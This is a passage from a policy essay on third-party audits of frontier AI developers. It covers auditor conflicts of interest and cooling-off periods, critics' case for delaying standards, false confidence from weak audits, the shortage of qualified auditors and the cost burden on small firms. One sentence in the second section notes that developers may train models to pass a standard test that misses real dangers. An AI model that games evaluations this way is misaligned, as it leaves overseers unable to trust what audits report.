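A registry can exclude the least competent auditors without making the rest strict. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer can apply once the report is finished. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods between auditing jobs and developer jobs, along with a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. American accounting has had such a body since the Enron scandal. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research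 and Transluce, so they know the field well but could also benefit from the demand the proposal would create.

### The case for waiting

Some critics of early standards think nobody yet knows enough to write good ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. It adds that experts disagree on the key risks and that it is hard to predict how people will use a system. A standard test for today's models may miss what makes later ones dangerous, while developers train their models to pass it.

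The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should begin with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both of California's audit laws for a similar reason. It objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The group's members would have to comply with any resulting system, so they have an interest in delay. But if a developer needs a different audit for each state, paperwork will use up money that could have gone into testing.

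A bad standard can also create false confidence, because people who hear that a tool has passed an audit may ask fewer questions about it than if it had never been audited. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system might ignore the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. New York City passed a law in 2021 that required audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

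Auditors are also scarce. If each of the six signers of the White House accord wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people who understood frontier models and had no conflicting ties to the developers. People in this field change employers often. Singer, Bateman and colleagues' report on California's law had 13 writers, of whom one now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives incident reports. A member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Strict cooling-off periods would leave even fewer people available. If the law requires more audits than qualified people can perform, companies will get quick audits from less qualified people.

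If buyers require audits, small firms could suffer most. The state laws' main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, but a bank or hospital might demand the same audit from every supplier. An audit that costs $300,000 is 10% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $3 million, compared with 0.06% for a developer just above the legal threshold. Buyers could avoid this by accepting a cheaper, narrower audit from suppliers whose products can do less harm, or by relying on the audit of the underlying model when a start-up has only built an application on it.

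Most of these objections apply more strongly to standardising the tests than to standardising what an audit report must contain. Even with immature methods, an auditor can state who chose and paid for the audit, what the company refused to show, and which conclusions rest on the company's word. Illinois will require a list of the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed. Such rules wouldn't prevent weak audits, but they would make them easier to recognise while better tests are being developed.
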